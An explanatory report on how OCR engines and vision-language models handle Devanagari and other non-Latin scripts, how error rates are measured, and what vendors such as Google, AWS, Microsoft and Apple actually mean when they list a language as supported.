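# Language gaps in AI text recognition and what they cost people who do not use English

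## How machines read text, and what it means to support a language

Text recognition, or optical character recognition (OCR), converts an image of printed or handwritten text into characters that a computer can store and process. A photograph of a page is a grid of coloured dots. Nobody can search it for a name, paste its text into a translation program or hear it through a screen reader (software that speaks text aloud for blind users) until a program called an OCR engine has worked out which letters the dots form. Few people buy an engine by itself. Engines are built into scanners, phone cameras, PDF readers, library catalogues and AI chatbots, and users may never learn which engine a product contains.

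OCR works well for English and a few other languages, less reliably for Hindi and Arabic, and hardly at all for most of the world's scripts. Researchers call many of the languages and scripts it handles worst "low-resource", meaning that they have little digital text and few labelled images for training an engine. The term does not refer to the number of users, which for some is in the tens of millions.

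### Languages, scripts and code points

A script is a set of written signs, and many languages can share one. English, Vietnamese and Yoruba all use the Latin script. Almost 200 languages in India and Nepal, including Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, use Devanagari, according to *Devanagari, Hindi* (Ishida, 2026), a technical description of the script. A language may also use several scripts. Kazakh speakers in Kazakhstan mostly write in Cyrillic, though the state is moving towards the Latin script, and those in China use an Arabic-based script. Punjabi speakers write in Gurmukhi in India and in Shahmukhi, another Arabic-based script, in Pakistan.

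Asking whether a system reads Punjabi is therefore incomplete without naming the script. Google Cloud, which sells OCR as an online service, lists Punjabi only in Gurmukhi and Kazakh only in Cyrillic, but has separate entries for Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin. For Sundanese, a language of Java, it writes the name in Sundanese letters but assigns the language to a general Latin recogniser.

An engine that can read one language may misread another written in the same script. Eleven official languages of India share Devanagari, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Devanāgarī Script Behaviour for Hindi* (2024), a draft national standard, describes how they differ. Marathi has a letter, ळ, that Hindi uses only for Marathi names. The letters for *l* and *sh* have different shapes in the two languages. Marathi and Nepali printers also tend to stack joined consonants that the official Hindi style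 sets side by side, so Marathi books contain shapes that are unfamiliar to an engine trained only on Hindi books.

Computers store all of these signs as numbers. The Unicode Standard assigns one number, called a code point, to each character or mark. For example, the Latin capital A is U+0041, and the Devanagari letter ह (*ha*) is U+0939. Version 17 of the standard covered 172 scripts (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, *GlotOCR Bench*, 2026). Version 18, which the Unicode Consortium released in September 2026, added more scripts, including the ancient Chinese Seal script, and brought the total number of characters to 172,808. Including a script in Unicode lets people type, store and send it, but does not help a computer recognise it in a picture.

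### How Devanagari builds a syllable

In Latin print, letters mostly stand apart in a row, and one shape usually corresponds to one code point. Neither is true of Devanagari. ICANN (2025), the body that coordinates internet domain names, notes in its rules for the script that the unit readers recognise at a glance is the written syllable, or *akshar*. The Unicode Consortium gives the syllable's standard form as (((C)C)C)V, or a vowel preceded by up to three consonants.

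A consonant letter by itself carries a short *a*, so क reads *ka*. A vowel sign (*matra*) above, below or beside the consonant changes the vowel, as in के (*ke*), कु (*ku*) and की (*kī*). A sign called the virama (्) removes the vowel, and if another consonant follows, the two normally merge into a single shape called a conjunct. In त्व (*tva*), the first consonant loses its vertical stroke and joins the second. In क्ष (*ksha*), the shapes are so fused that a learner could not guess the original consonants.

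A good font may contain hundreds of conjunct shapes, but Unicode has no code points for them. It encodes क्ष as the sequence क, virama, ष, so an engine has to recognize one shape and output three code points. The same three code points can also appear as a fused shape in one font and as a half-letter beside a full one in another. A font that lacks the conjunct altogether will print the virama as a visible mark under the first consonant.

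The order of characters on the page can also differ from their order in storage. In Devanagari, the sign for short *i* is written to the left of its consonant, but Unicode stores it after the consonant, following pronunciation. In शक्ति (*shakti*, "power"), the sign appears before the whole conjunct, while the stored sequence is श, क, virama, त, *i*. An engine that transcribed the shapes from left to right would misspell the word.

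Finally, a horizontal headline (*shirorekha*) runs along the top of each word and joins its letters, with small breaks at letters such as थ and भ. Some of the distinctions below it are easy to miss, such as the one Ishida shows between छग, two separate consonants, and छ्ग, a conjunct.

### Two kinds of engine

A classical text recognition engine first cleans the image by straightening a tilted page and separating dark ink from light paper. Then it finds the lines of text. On a plain printed page, it can do much of this by counting the dark pixels in each row, since rows that cross text contain a lot of ink and rows between lines contain almost none. This is not enough for street signs and crumpled receipts, so newer engines use a neural network that draws a box around each word or line.

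The engine then recognises the shapes. Older engines cut a line into letters wherever they found a vertical strip of white, and compared each piece with stored examples. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the headline (the bar along the top of the letters) fills in those strips, so developers of Hindi engines commonly erased it before cutting. In most current classical engines, a neural network instead moves along the uncut line and gives, at each position, a probability for every character on a fixed list. A decoding step then turns these probabilities into text.

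Finally, the engine checks its reading against a language model, which here may be only a word list or a table of how often one letter follows another. An *r* and an *n* printed close together look like an *m*, so the engine may not be able to tell "corner" from "comer" by shape alone. In that case, the language model favours "corner" because it is far more common.

An engine can output only the characters on its fixed list, so one whose list holds only Latin characters cannot output क, however sharp the image. It outputs the closest Latin characters instead, or it detects no text and returns a blank. Usually the result is gibberish with low confidence scores, and anyone who looks at it can tell that something has failed.

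A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. When it does OCR, one part of the model, the encoder, divides the image into patches and converts them into lists of numbers. A second part, the decoder, is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. It writes the transcription one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image and everything it has written so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. In symbols, with t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens:

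P(text | image) = P(t₁ | image) × P(t₂ | image, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) × …

Knowledge of the language therefore influences every choice, whereas a classical engine applies it at the end. This helps with a smudged word in a familiar language, since the sentence so far often makes the right reading obvious. It also means the model can write a plausible sentence that is not on the page.

This becomes a serious weakness when the script is unfamiliar. The model's vocabulary may well include the right characters, but if training never linked them to their shapes, the decoder falls back on text it has learned to produce. Kargaran and colleagues call this cross-script hallucination, meaning output in a different script from the one in the image. A model given Thaana, the script of the Maldives, may write Arabic, and one given Gujarati may write Devanagari. A librarian who cannot read Gujarati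 has no easy way to notice the error. In tests of 158 scripts, fluent text in the wrong script was by far the most common failure, though the researchers also recorded empty answers and what they call artifacts, such as endless digits or punctuation.

The two designs also make different mistakes in a script that both can read. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) compared ten systems on Hindi and sorted the errors of four by type. On the same 100 clean sentences, the classical engine EasyOCR made 69 errors in numerals and 3 in conjuncts, while Unlimited-OCR, a vision-language model built for documents, made 4 in numerals and 68 in conjuncts. Developers sometimes add post-correction, a second program that repairs errors in an engine's output. The program is trained on pairs of faulty and correct text, so it has to suit the engine it corrects.

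### Counting the errors

To score an engine, a tester needs images whose correct text is already known. An easy way to make them is to draw digital text with a font, which produces what is called rendered text. The alternative is to scan or photograph real pages and have people type them out, which is slow and requires typists who know the script. Rendered text has no stains, faded ink or curling paper unless the tester adds imitations of them, and scores on it tend to overstate how well the engine reads real pages.

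The usual measure is the character error rate (CER). A program finds the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the correct text, and divides by the length of the correct text (N):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is calculated like character error rate (CER) but counts words instead of characters, so one wrong letter makes the whole word an error. Acc@5 is the share of test items that an engine transcribes with a CER of 5% or less. That allows five mistakes in a 100-character sentence and one in a 30-character sentence. Kargaran and colleagues use Acc@5 as their main test of whether a model can work in a script at all.

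For Hindi, "character" normally means "code point", and this has odd consequences. The word *Hindi* itself has two common spellings. In हिन्दी the *n* is a consonant that forms a conjunct with the *d*. In हिंदी a dot over the first syllable takes its place; as Michigan State University's *Nasal Sounds in Hindi* explains, the dot stands for whichever nasal sound matches the next consonant. Suppose the correct text has the conjunct and the engine outputs the dot:

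| Correct text: हिन्दी | Output: हिंदी | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| ह (U+0939) | ह (U+0939) | none |
| ि (U+093F) | ि (U+093F) | none |
| न (U+0928) | ं (U+0902) | substitution |
| ् (U+094D) | nothing | deletion |
| द (U+0926) | द (U+0926) | none |
| ी (U+0940) | ी (U+0940) | none |

Two edits in six code points give a CER of 33%, and the word error rate is 100%. If the spelling with the dot is the correct text instead, it has only five code points, and the CER rises to 40%. No Hindi reader would call either word wrong. The official rule prefers the spelling that the table counts as an error. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces guidance from the Central Hindi Directorate, the government office for Hindi spelling, to write the dot when the next consonant belongs to the same class as the nasal, as *d* does here. The directorate has been trying to settle such matters since 1967 and revised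 the Government of India's spelling standard, *Devanagari Lipi tatha Hindi Vartani Manakikaran*, in 2024. An editor who needs the exact spelling on the page would still count the dot as an error, but the two words are the same to someone listening to a screen reader.

One such mismatch is enough to fail any sentence shorter than 40 characters under Acc@5. Invisible differences may also lower the score. For example, Unicode can encode the letter क़ (*qa*) as either one code point or क plus a dot below. Singh removes that problem by converting all text to a single form before scoring, but the conversion does not cover every case. Ishida warns that computers still treat the vowel sign ो and an identical-looking sequence of two other signs as different text.

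The measure can also make an engine look better than it is. If an engine drops the virama from शक्ति and outputs शकति, the CER is one deletion in five code points, or 20%, although one of the word's two written syllables has split in two. Singh acknowledges that his own code-point CER figures understate damage to the structure of the script, because a single visible character spans several code points.

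CER can also exceed 100%, because an engine may insert far more text than the page holds. On blurred Hindi images, Singh measured 111.8% for DeepSeek-OCR, another vision-language model, after a few of its outputs got stuck repeating text. The worst was about 71 times the correct length. Kargaran and colleagues cap the rate at 100%, ignore spaces, and score each output in four versions (as written, reversed, in lower case and without combining marks), keeping the best score, so their error rates are not directly comparable with Singh's.

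### What "supported" can mean

A product page that lists Hindi as supported may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the software accepts Hindi, meaning that the language appears in a menu or the program takes a Hindi image without an error message. A stronger claim is that the software reads Hindi accurately, which only a test can show. The third is that the maker tests Hindi regularly, so its results would show whether an update had made recognition worse. Regular testing does not tell a buyer how good those results are.

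Google Cloud is unusually explicit about what it means to support a language. It calls languages "supported" if it prioritises and regularly evaluates them, and "experimental" if they are under development without regular evaluation. It processes "mapped" languages with the recogniser for another language or a general one; Yoruba, for instance, goes to a Latin model. But Google also describes mapped languages as supported through the mapping, so "supported" has two meanings on the same page.

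Any of these claims can be true without the others. Singh tried to include LlamaParse, a commercial document reader, in his Hindi comparison but left it out of the results because it accepted the Hindi pages and returned Latin text for every image. A general-purpose vision-language model may read a language well even if its maker has never tested or listed that language. The first claim means almost nothing for such models, since they accept any image.

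Support for a language can be missing, meaning that an engine cannot produce the right script except by accident, or poor, meaning that the output is in the right script but has too many mistakes to rely on. CER alone can fail to distinguish the two, so Kargaran and colleagues also measure script accuracy, which records only whether the output is in the correct script. A sharper scan or a post-correction program may fix a Hindi page with a wrong vowel sign in every line, because most of the text is already correct. Neither is likely to help with a Gujarati page that has come out as fluent Devanagari, because that page needs an engine that has learned the Gujarati script.

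## What product documentation says is covered

Most people who want to know whether a product reads their language check the maker's list of supported languages. Such a list is good evidence of what a company is prepared to promise, since anyone can recount it without running the software, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because none of the companies below gives error rates beside the language names. Companies also revise their lists without announcing it, so the date of each list matters.

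### Google's three levels

In August 2026, the language list for Cloud Vision, Google Cloud's online OCR service, had 230 entries. Google regularly evaluates the 61 "supported" entries but not the 36 "experimental" ones, and it passes the 133 "mapped" ones to another recogniser. The list covers fewer than 230 languages because some entries are variants of the same language. Russian has two supported entries, for its modern and older spelling, and the mapped entries include British English and Canadian French, as well as Old Norse.

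Google gives no test results or minimum score for the languages Cloud Vision supports. Software sends images to the service through one of two request types, TEXT_DETECTION or DOCUMENT_TEXT_DETECTION. If the software does not name the language, DOCUMENT_TEXT_DETECTION can detect all the supported languages, but TEXT_DETECTION can detect only some of them. A developer who uses TEXT_DETECTION may therefore have to send a "language hint", such as the code *hi* for Hindi. The app's user usually cannot choose the request type or the hint.

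The experimental level includes Urdu, Burmese and Amharic, which each have tens of millions of speakers, alongside Latin and Esperanto. A Latin-script model handles 117 of the 133 mapped entries, a Cyrillic model handles 13 and a Chinese model handles three. Google warns that the service is more likely to mistake a mapped language for a similar one. Google does not say which letters the Latin-script model can output, so a Yoruba reader cannot tell from the list whether it can output ẹ and ọ.

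Some of Google's mappings look wrong. Google lists Latin as the script for Turkmen and Crimean Tatar but assigns both to the Cyrillic model. Either the entries contain a mistake or that model also handles Latin letters.

The supported and experimental languages together use 29 scripts, counting Chinese, Japanese and Korean writing as one each. That is about a sixth of the scripts in Unicode, although many of the others are ancient.

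### India's 22 scheduled languages

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution names 22 languages. All but Sanskrit have more than a million speakers in India, and together they are written in about a dozen scripts, so they are a good test of how well a product's list of supported languages covers those from outside Europe and East Asia.

The table compares Cloud Vision with two other products. ML Kit is Google's toolkit for apps that read text on the phone itself, and its column follows Google's list for the toolkit as of June 2026. Amazon Textract is a document-reading service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its column follows AWS's page of fixed limits, *Set Quotas in Amazon Textract*, as of November 2026.

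| Language | Main script | Cloud Vision | ML Kit | Textract (print) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali | supported | absent | absent |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | supported | absent | absent |
| Hindi | Devanagari | supported | supported | listed |
| Kannada | Kannada | supported | absent | absent |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | supported | absent | absent |
| Marathi | Devanagari | supported | supported | absent |
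| Nepali | Devanagari | supported | supported | absent |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi | supported | absent | absent |
| Tamil | Tamil | supported | absent | absent |
| Telugu | Telugu | supported | absent | absent |
| Assamese | Bengali | experimental | absent | absent |
| Odia | Odia | experimental | absent | absent |
| Sanskrit | Devanagari | experimental | experimental | absent |
| Urdu | Arabic-based | experimental | absent | absent |
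| Bodo | Devanagari | absent | absent | absent |
| Dogri | Devanagari | absent | absent | absent |
| Kashmiri | Arabic-based | absent | absent | absent |
| Konkani | Devanagari | absent | absent | absent |
| Maithili | Devanagari | absent | absent | absent |
| Manipuri | Meetei Mayek, Bengali | absent | absent | absent |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | absent | absent | absent |
| Sindhi | Arabic-based, Devanagari | absent | absent | absent |

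Cloud Vision covers 14 of the 22 languages, ten as supported and four as experimental. ML Kit covers four and Textract covers one.

The two Google columns differ because ML Kit, the toolkit that works on the phone, handles far fewer scripts than the online service. It recognizes only Latin, Chinese, Devanagari, Japanese and Korean, and all but Latin require version 2. An app that relies on ML Kit can therefore offer Nepali but not Bengali, Telugu, Arabic, Russian or Tamil, even though the online service supports Tamil.

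In ML Kit's list, Google also assigns Ossetic and Turkmen to a "Cyrillic script model", yet no language in Cyrillic appears among the toolkit's supported or experimental languages. These entries are probably left over from a longer list.

### What "more than 40 languages" means in Textract

AWS says Textract supports more than 40 languages. Its limits page lists 40, with Serbian appearing twice, once for each script, and Chinese appearing once for both Simplified and Traditional characters. Hindi is the only Indian language on the list.

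The figure holds for printed text and a few related features. For the rest of the product, AWS's *Amazon Textract FAQs* gives much shorter lists:

| What Textract does | Languages, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reads printed text; finds tables, page layout and signatures | more than 40, including Hindi |
| Extracts form fields and checkboxes | English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish |
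| Sorts documents, summarises them and extracts chosen fields with generative AI (Textract Insights) | the same six |
| Reads handwriting, invoices, receipts and identity documents; answers questions about a page | English |

Suppose a hospital in Lucknow scans admission forms with printed Hindi labels and handwritten answers. Textract can return the printed word नाम (*nām*, "name"), but AWS does not support reading the handwritten answer beside it, which the hospital needs, or matching the answer to its label. The AWS tool for identity documents would not help with the patient's papers either, since it accepts only US passports and US driver's licences.

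The page of limits also contradicts itself. It lists Hindi as a supported language, but the list of characters that Textract detects, further down the page, contains only Latin letters, digits, punctuation and symbols. It includes the rupee sign (₹) but no characters from Devanagari, the script used to write Hindi, and no Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese characters. AWS probably added languages and forgot to update the character list, but a developer who checks only that list will conclude that Textract cannot read Hindi.

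Textract's coverage grew recently, though AWS does not give a date in either document. It supported six languages by November 2020, when AWS's *Amazon Textract supports handwriting and five new languages* (2020) announced Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and French. AWS's *Amazon Textract announces accuracy and feature updates to DetectDocumentText and AnalyzeDocument APIs* (2025) covered superscripts, rotated text and low-resolution faxes but no new languages. In a product comparison from the summer of 2026, Apryse, which sells competing software, wrote that Textract read six languages, "unchanged since November 2020".

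If Apryse was right, Textract's language expansion came in the second half of 2026. It may have come earlier, because Apryse has a commercial reason to make Textract's language support look limited and may not have checked recently. Older comparisons that list Textract as not supporting Hindi are wrong now, though they may have been correct when written.

### Print and handwriting

Other companies also promise much less for handwriting than for print. In August 2026 Google Cloud, which lists handwriting support by script, supported Latin, Japanese and Korean, and offered Bengali, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek and Vietnamese as experimental. Hindi, which is written in Devanagari, was therefore supported in print but only experimental in handwriting. The handwriting list did not include the Tamil, Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Gurmukhi or Arabic scripts. None of India's 22 scheduled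 languages had full handwriting support in its main script.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has a similar gap. Microsoft's *OCR*, an overview of the engine as of March 2026, lists Hindi and Arabic among the languages covered for print, along with other languages in the Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari scripts. It does not mention the Bengali, Tamil or Telugu scripts. Hindi and Arabic are not among the nine languages it lists for handwriting, which are English, Simplified Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

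A claim that a product "supports Hindi", with no further detail, usually refers to print. Print support is enough for a publisher digitising novels, but a court, clinic or land registry whose clerks filled in the records by hand also needs handwriting recognition.

### Lists that depend on the device or the app

For some products, users have to check in the software which languages it covers. Text Extractor, part of Microsoft's free PowerToys utilities for Windows, copies text from the screen but recognises only languages whose OCR pack is on the computer. In its guide, Microsoft gives a command that lists the available packs and explains that OCR does not support a language missing from the list. The guide's example output shows packs for Greek, two varieties of English and two of Spanish.

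Readers therefore cannot tell from the guide whether Windows has a Hindi pack. A user has to run the command and look for an entry containing *hi-IN*, the usual code for Hindi in India. Azure supports Hindi, but that does not mean Windows has a pack for it, because the cloud service and the Windows packs have separate lists.

Many iPhone and Mac apps read text through Vision, Apple software that any developer can build on. According to Apple's *Recognizing Text in Images*, the languages available depend on whether the app is set to fast or accurate recognition and on which revision of Vision it uses. Two apps on the same phone may therefore read different languages. Vision also gives preference to English unless the developer specifies other languages.

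Tesseract, a free engine that many other products contain, has a separate model file for each language. It has files for 15 of India's 22 scheduled languages, which are the 14 on Cloud Vision's list plus Sindhi. It also has a file for the Devanagari script as a whole, which users can try on Maithili or Dogri. A product built on Tesseract may include only a few of these files, and the fact that a language has a file does not show how accurately Tesseract reads it.

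### Languages that an iPhone speaks but does not read

Live Text lets iPhone users select and copy words in a photograph. As of August 2026, Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* lists 24 languages for it, counting regional varieties of a language as one and Cantonese separately from Chinese. The only entry for India is Indian English.

The same document lists many more languages for VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, and two related speech features, including Hindi, Bengali, Bhojpuri, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. A blind person in Patna can have an iPhone read a text message aloud in Hindi because the message already consists of characters. If a relative sends a photograph of a letter written in Hindi instead, the picture must first be turned into text, and Apple does not list Hindi for that step.

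Apple's features for blind and low-vision users do not fill this gap. Magnifier, an app that enlarges what the camera sees, has its own list of languages for text detection, and the only entry for India is again English. That list includes Arabic but the Live Text list does not, so coverage differs even between two Apple features that read text from the camera.

Apple provides a Hindi dictionary, and 9to5Mac found Hindi among the languages of Apple's Translate app in a test version of iOS 27, the next iPhone operating system. Having language data for translation and speech evidently does not give a company an OCR engine for the same language, since the engine has to be trained to recognize the shapes of written characters.

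Apple's August list covers iOS 26, and iClarified (2026) published release notes for iOS 27 on 9 September. At the June announcement, Apple showed a slide of more than 250 changes, which 9to5Mac's *Apple officially announces iOS 27, the next major iPhone update* (2026) transcribed. They included faster text recognition in photos and documents, and Hindi and Marathi support for Scribble, which converts Apple Pencil handwriting on an iPad into typed text as a person writes. Scribble can track the pencil's movement, so this is a different task from reading handwriting in a photograph. The slide listed no new Live Text languages, so Apple probably did not add Hindi to Live Text in iOS 27, though it could have left such a change off a slide of highlights.

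### A Hindi engine that failed its maker's test

Companies rarely explain why a language is missing. OCR.space, an online OCR service, did so in a forum thread titled *OCR.space language missing*, after a user could not find the option for Hindi, which the service mentioned as a supported language. OCR.space replied that it had tried a new engine that included Hindi the year before, but removed the engine because the results "were not good enough". It planned to try again the following year. The thread is undated, and it is unclear whether Hindi has returned.

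A language can stay listed after support for it ends. The user in the thread had read about Hindi support after OCR.space withdrew it. Leaving out a language can also be a decision about quality, as it was here, though OCR.space did not say how many errors its engine made or how many it would have accepted. Another company with an equally weak engine could have kept offering and listing Hindi, and customers comparing the two lists would have preferred that company despite its lower standard.

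LandingAI, which sells software for extracting data from documents, grades the languages it supports. It puts English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and seven others under "Strong Support" and says they typically give consistent, accurate results. Hindi and Arabic fall under "Moderate Support", where results vary with the font and the clarity of the image. A buyer can tell from the grades that Hindi will probably work less well than German, but not by how much. LandingAI applies the grades to only two of its models. A third, DPT-3 Verity, reads only documents in Latin script.

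### What a list cannot tell a reader

Controlled tests have found that two products that both list Hindi may differ greatly in accuracy. Google's label "supported" is the most informative of those above, because Google at least promises to evaluate those languages regularly. AWS makes no such promise for the languages that Textract reads in print.

A tool may still work on a language that its documentation doesn't list. In a thread on an AWS customer forum, *Is Textract aware of document language and character set*, someone asked how to improve Textract's results on Czech documents. A respondent said that Czech was not on the official list but that, in their experience, Textract could still work well on other unlisted languages in Latin letters, such as Indonesian and Malay. The respondent gave no measurements, but the claim is plausible because Indonesian and Malay use the same basic letters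 as English. AWS has since added Czech to the list, but not Indonesian or Malay.

Maithili could benefit in the same way. It uses Devanagari, so a recogniser for Hindi can already output nearly all the characters it needs. But an engine that checks its reading against Hindi vocabulary might replace Maithili words with similar Hindi ones. For example, it might change अछि (*achhi*), the Maithili for "is", to अच्छी (*achchhī*), the Hindi for "good". A Maithili page could come out mostly correct, with errors that are easy to overlook because they are real Hindi words.

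Google's list gives Maithili speakers no guidance on this, because it maps more than a hundred languages to its Latin model but none to a Devanagari one. The same is true for Bodo, Dogri and Konkani speakers. For these four languages, "absent" means that Google makes no promise. To find out how well the service works, users need to try it on some pages and have a fluent reader check the result.

Santali is in a worse position because its own script, Ol Chiki, does not appear on Google's list for any language, so there is no related recogniser to fall back on. An engine may still return text for a script it does not support. In *Questions for Apple Support / Apple Vision Team*, a user of Apple's developer forum reported that Live Text, which lists Thai but not Khmer, had been turning Khmer text into Thai characters since iOS 17.

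## Why most engines cover few languages

Many of the same languages are missing from the lists of supported languages that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple publish. The usual explanation is a shortage of training data. Experiments support this, and they also point to smaller causes, such as overlapping words in some scripts. There is much less evidence for other explanations, including commercial ones.

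### Training data

An engine learns a script from images paired with the correct text, and developers have collected most of these pairs in a few languages. The training data described in *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) included 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages. Roughly 25 million were in Chinese and English, which leaves an average of about 50,000 pages for each of the others. To add languages to its own document reader, NVIDIA machine-translated scientific papers into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025).

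Typing out millions of training pages by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have an existing model transcribe them. GPT-4o transcribed about 250,000 pages for *olmOCR* (2025), whose developers chose it partly for its low cost. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (Faraz, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) explains that Krutrim, an Indian AI company, ran more than seven million book pages through Google Cloud's OCR and trained its own engine on the results. The pages included 1.9 million in Hindi and 48,000 in Odia.

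This shortcut works only for scripts the labelling engine can already read. All ten Indian languages in Krutrim's training data are on Google's list. Santali is not, so the engine would probably have labelled its pages in the wrong script or not at all.

Engines also need plain digital text, from which their built-in language model learns which words and spellings are likely. Books could supply a lot of this text, but not if no engine can read their script. Without it, the next language model is no better than the last, and an engine built on it still cannot read the books.

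Sanskrit, which uses the same script as Hindi, has escaped this loop. *One Model is All You Need* (2024) describes a Sanskrit language model trained on about 5.2 billion characters from a collection made mostly by OCR of scanned books. Two hand-typed collections added only 256 million.

The same divide affects FinePDFs, a collection of 475 million PDF documents in 1,733 languages that developers use to train language models. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the makers of FinePDFs extracted stored text where a PDF had it and used an engine called RolmOCR for pages that were only images. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, RolmOCR accurately transcribed 0.2% of sentences in low-resource scripts. Scanned pages in most of those scripts are therefore likely to yield gibberish or text in another script, while scanned Polish can become training text.

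OCR output can contain errors and still help improve machine translation. For *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022), Ignat, Maillard and colleagues used Tesseract to read Nepali books, machine-translated 30,000 of the sentences into English, and trained a translation model on the pairs. This improved English-to-Nepali translation by 7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. They also inserted typical OCR errors into clean Khmer, Pashto and Tamil text. Training on text with a CER of up to about 4% worked almost as well as training on clean text. Wrong characters did more harm than missing or extra ones. With 20,000 training sentences, a CER of 20% lowered the score by about 6 BLEU points if the errors were substitutions and about 2 if they were deletions or insertions.

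Google's engine met the 4% standard for most of the 60 languages that Ignat and colleagues tested on artificial pages, but not for Khmer (9.0% error rate), Burmese (9.8%) or Pashto (15.9%). The study's error rates on real PDFs are much higher but less reliable. Google's engine and Tesseract both had a 25.1% error rate on Swedish PDFs, although both had read Swedish almost perfectly on artificial pages. Two different engines are unlikely to have the same error rate, so the reference text probably did not match the PDF.

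Later work shows that some languages can escape the loop with very little text. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, ran OCR on old grammars and dictionaries for 20 languages and extracted an average of 2,578 translated sentences for each. When they gave a language model 512 of these as examples, its average score for translating into the languages rose from 14 to 30 on chrF++, another 100-point measure of overlap. But the books were in letters that an engine could already read. Most of the 20 languages use the Latin script, and linguists had often used Latin letters for the others too, including Chuvash, which is normally written in Cyrillic.

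A shared script can help in the same way. *Automatic Identification of Closely-related Indian Languages* (2018) reports finding no OCR for Braj, Bhojpuri, Awadhi or Magahi. The team used Google's Hindi engine, which worked "rather well" because all four languages share the Devanagari script with Hindi, and had native speakers correct the output.

Two experiments suggest that a lack of training is a cause of poor reading. In *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?* (Pipatanakul, 2026), training on real Thai pages cut a small model's median character error rate on print from 14.5% to 1.3%, with no change to its design. Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the language and script of each image, along with a list of every character in it, but this made no difference in 125 of 149 scripts. The hint should have helped if the model's only problem had been identifying the script, so it apparently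 had not learned which shape went with which character.

### Fonts

A developer without labelled pages can instead train an engine on rendered text, if there are fonts for the script. Google Fonts, a free library, offers 1,907 font families for the Latin script. The median is 59 families per script for the nine scripts that Kargaran and colleagues class as mid-resource, which include Arabic, Devanagari and Thai, and one for the 148 low-resource scripts.

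An engine trained on a single font may fail on print that looks different. Pipatanakul tested this by training one model on Thai text in many fonts and another on the same text in one font. On printed pages, the single-font model's median character error rate (CER) was only 0.6 points higher when the models read whole pages, and 2.2 points higher when they read region by region. On handwriting, it was 6.7 to 13.4 points higher, partly because the other model's training fonts included some that imitate handwriting.

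Training on a single font therefore helps a lot with printed text, at least in Thai. But the model could already read some Thai, so its earlier training must have included other fonts. A model learning an entirely new script might need a wider variety of fonts.

Having the right fonts may matter more than having many. Pipatanakul found 693 font names in a sample of Thai PDFs, but the ten most common accounted for 81% of the characters. The fonts in older books are harder to match. *MILPaC* (2023), a collection of Indian legal texts, omits parts of some scanned Acts because two OCR systems could not read the old Bengali type. The paper suggests that the engines had learned from newer fonts.

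Fonts also depend on software that joins the letters and puts the marks in place. Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz (2026, *From Zero to OCR*) built an engine for Kashmiri in its Arabic-based script, using only four fonts and a body of digital text. At first they prepared the text with a common tool for Arabic, which deleted Kashmiri vowel marks without warning, and the engine's CER on test pages was 35.2%. When they drew the same pages correctly, the CER fell to 10.2%.

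Both tests used the same engine. In the first, it lost points for failing to read marks that were not in the images, so the comparison measures only how their absence affected the test scores. It does not measure the effect on training, but an engine trained on such images would presumably never learn the marks.

### The structure of scripts

Devanagari merges consonants, Arabic letters join and change shape with their position, and Khmer places some consonants beneath others. These scripts are complicated, but that may not be why engines read them badly.

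Japanese mixes three scripts and uses thousands of characters, yet the models that Kargaran and colleagues tested transcribed it accurately more often, on average, than Latin-script text. A large number of characters evidently does not prevent good OCR, though it does cause some errors. GPT-4.1 tended to replace rare Chinese characters with common ones, and its score on the rare ones rose by more than 20 percentage points when it had the list of correct characters.

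But Japanese characters stand apart in even squares, so results on Japanese are weak evidence of how engines handle scripts that join or stack their signs. Devanagari is a better test, and Kargaran and colleagues found that models generally handle its conjuncts well. All ten systems in Singh's comparison had a character error rate below 4% on clean Hindi images. Complexity alone does not explain which scripts engines can read, because models also fail on some very simple ones. Ogham, an early medieval Irish alphabet, consists mainly of short strokes along a line, yet the models almost always transcribed it as Latin.

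Some scripts are harder to process than others. Kashmiri books use a style called Nastaliq, in which each word slopes downwards, neighbouring words overlap, and small marks sit well above and below the letters. Iqbal and colleagues' engine finds each word and then reads it. When they cropped the words tightly, they cut off many of the marks, and the character error rate (CER) was 37.0%. Leaving a margin at the sides lowered it to 26.4%, and adding a margin above and below lowered it to 18.5%.

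The word finder's default settings also produced 580 surplus boxes, often several around one word, so the engine read the same word more than once. Stricter settings cut the surplus to 120 and reduced the CER on whole pages from 19.5% to 10.0%. Neither repair required retraining, but someone had to look at Kashmiri pages to discover that they were needed.

Iqbal and colleagues had earlier tried to read whole lines at once, but two such engines stopped improving at error rates of 41% and 48%, which the researchers attribute to the sloping words. Other researchers have built successful whole-line engines for Urdu, which is also written in the Nastaliq style but has far more training data. Nastaliq may therefore require more examples than Kashmiri has.

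### Old encodings and fonts

Unicode has included Devanagari since 1991, but for years many Indian publishers used fonts that didn't follow it. Kruti Dev, a popular Hindi font of the 1990s, assigns Devanagari shapes to the codes for Latin letters. A typist who wants हिन्दी (*Hindi*) types *fgUnh*. The page looks right, but the file contains five Latin letters, so a search for हिन्दी finds nothing. *Using Chinese Text Processing Technique*, a 1995 paper, describes this as the usual method in Indian word processors of the time, which stored about a hundred letter shapes in a code designed for single-byte characters.

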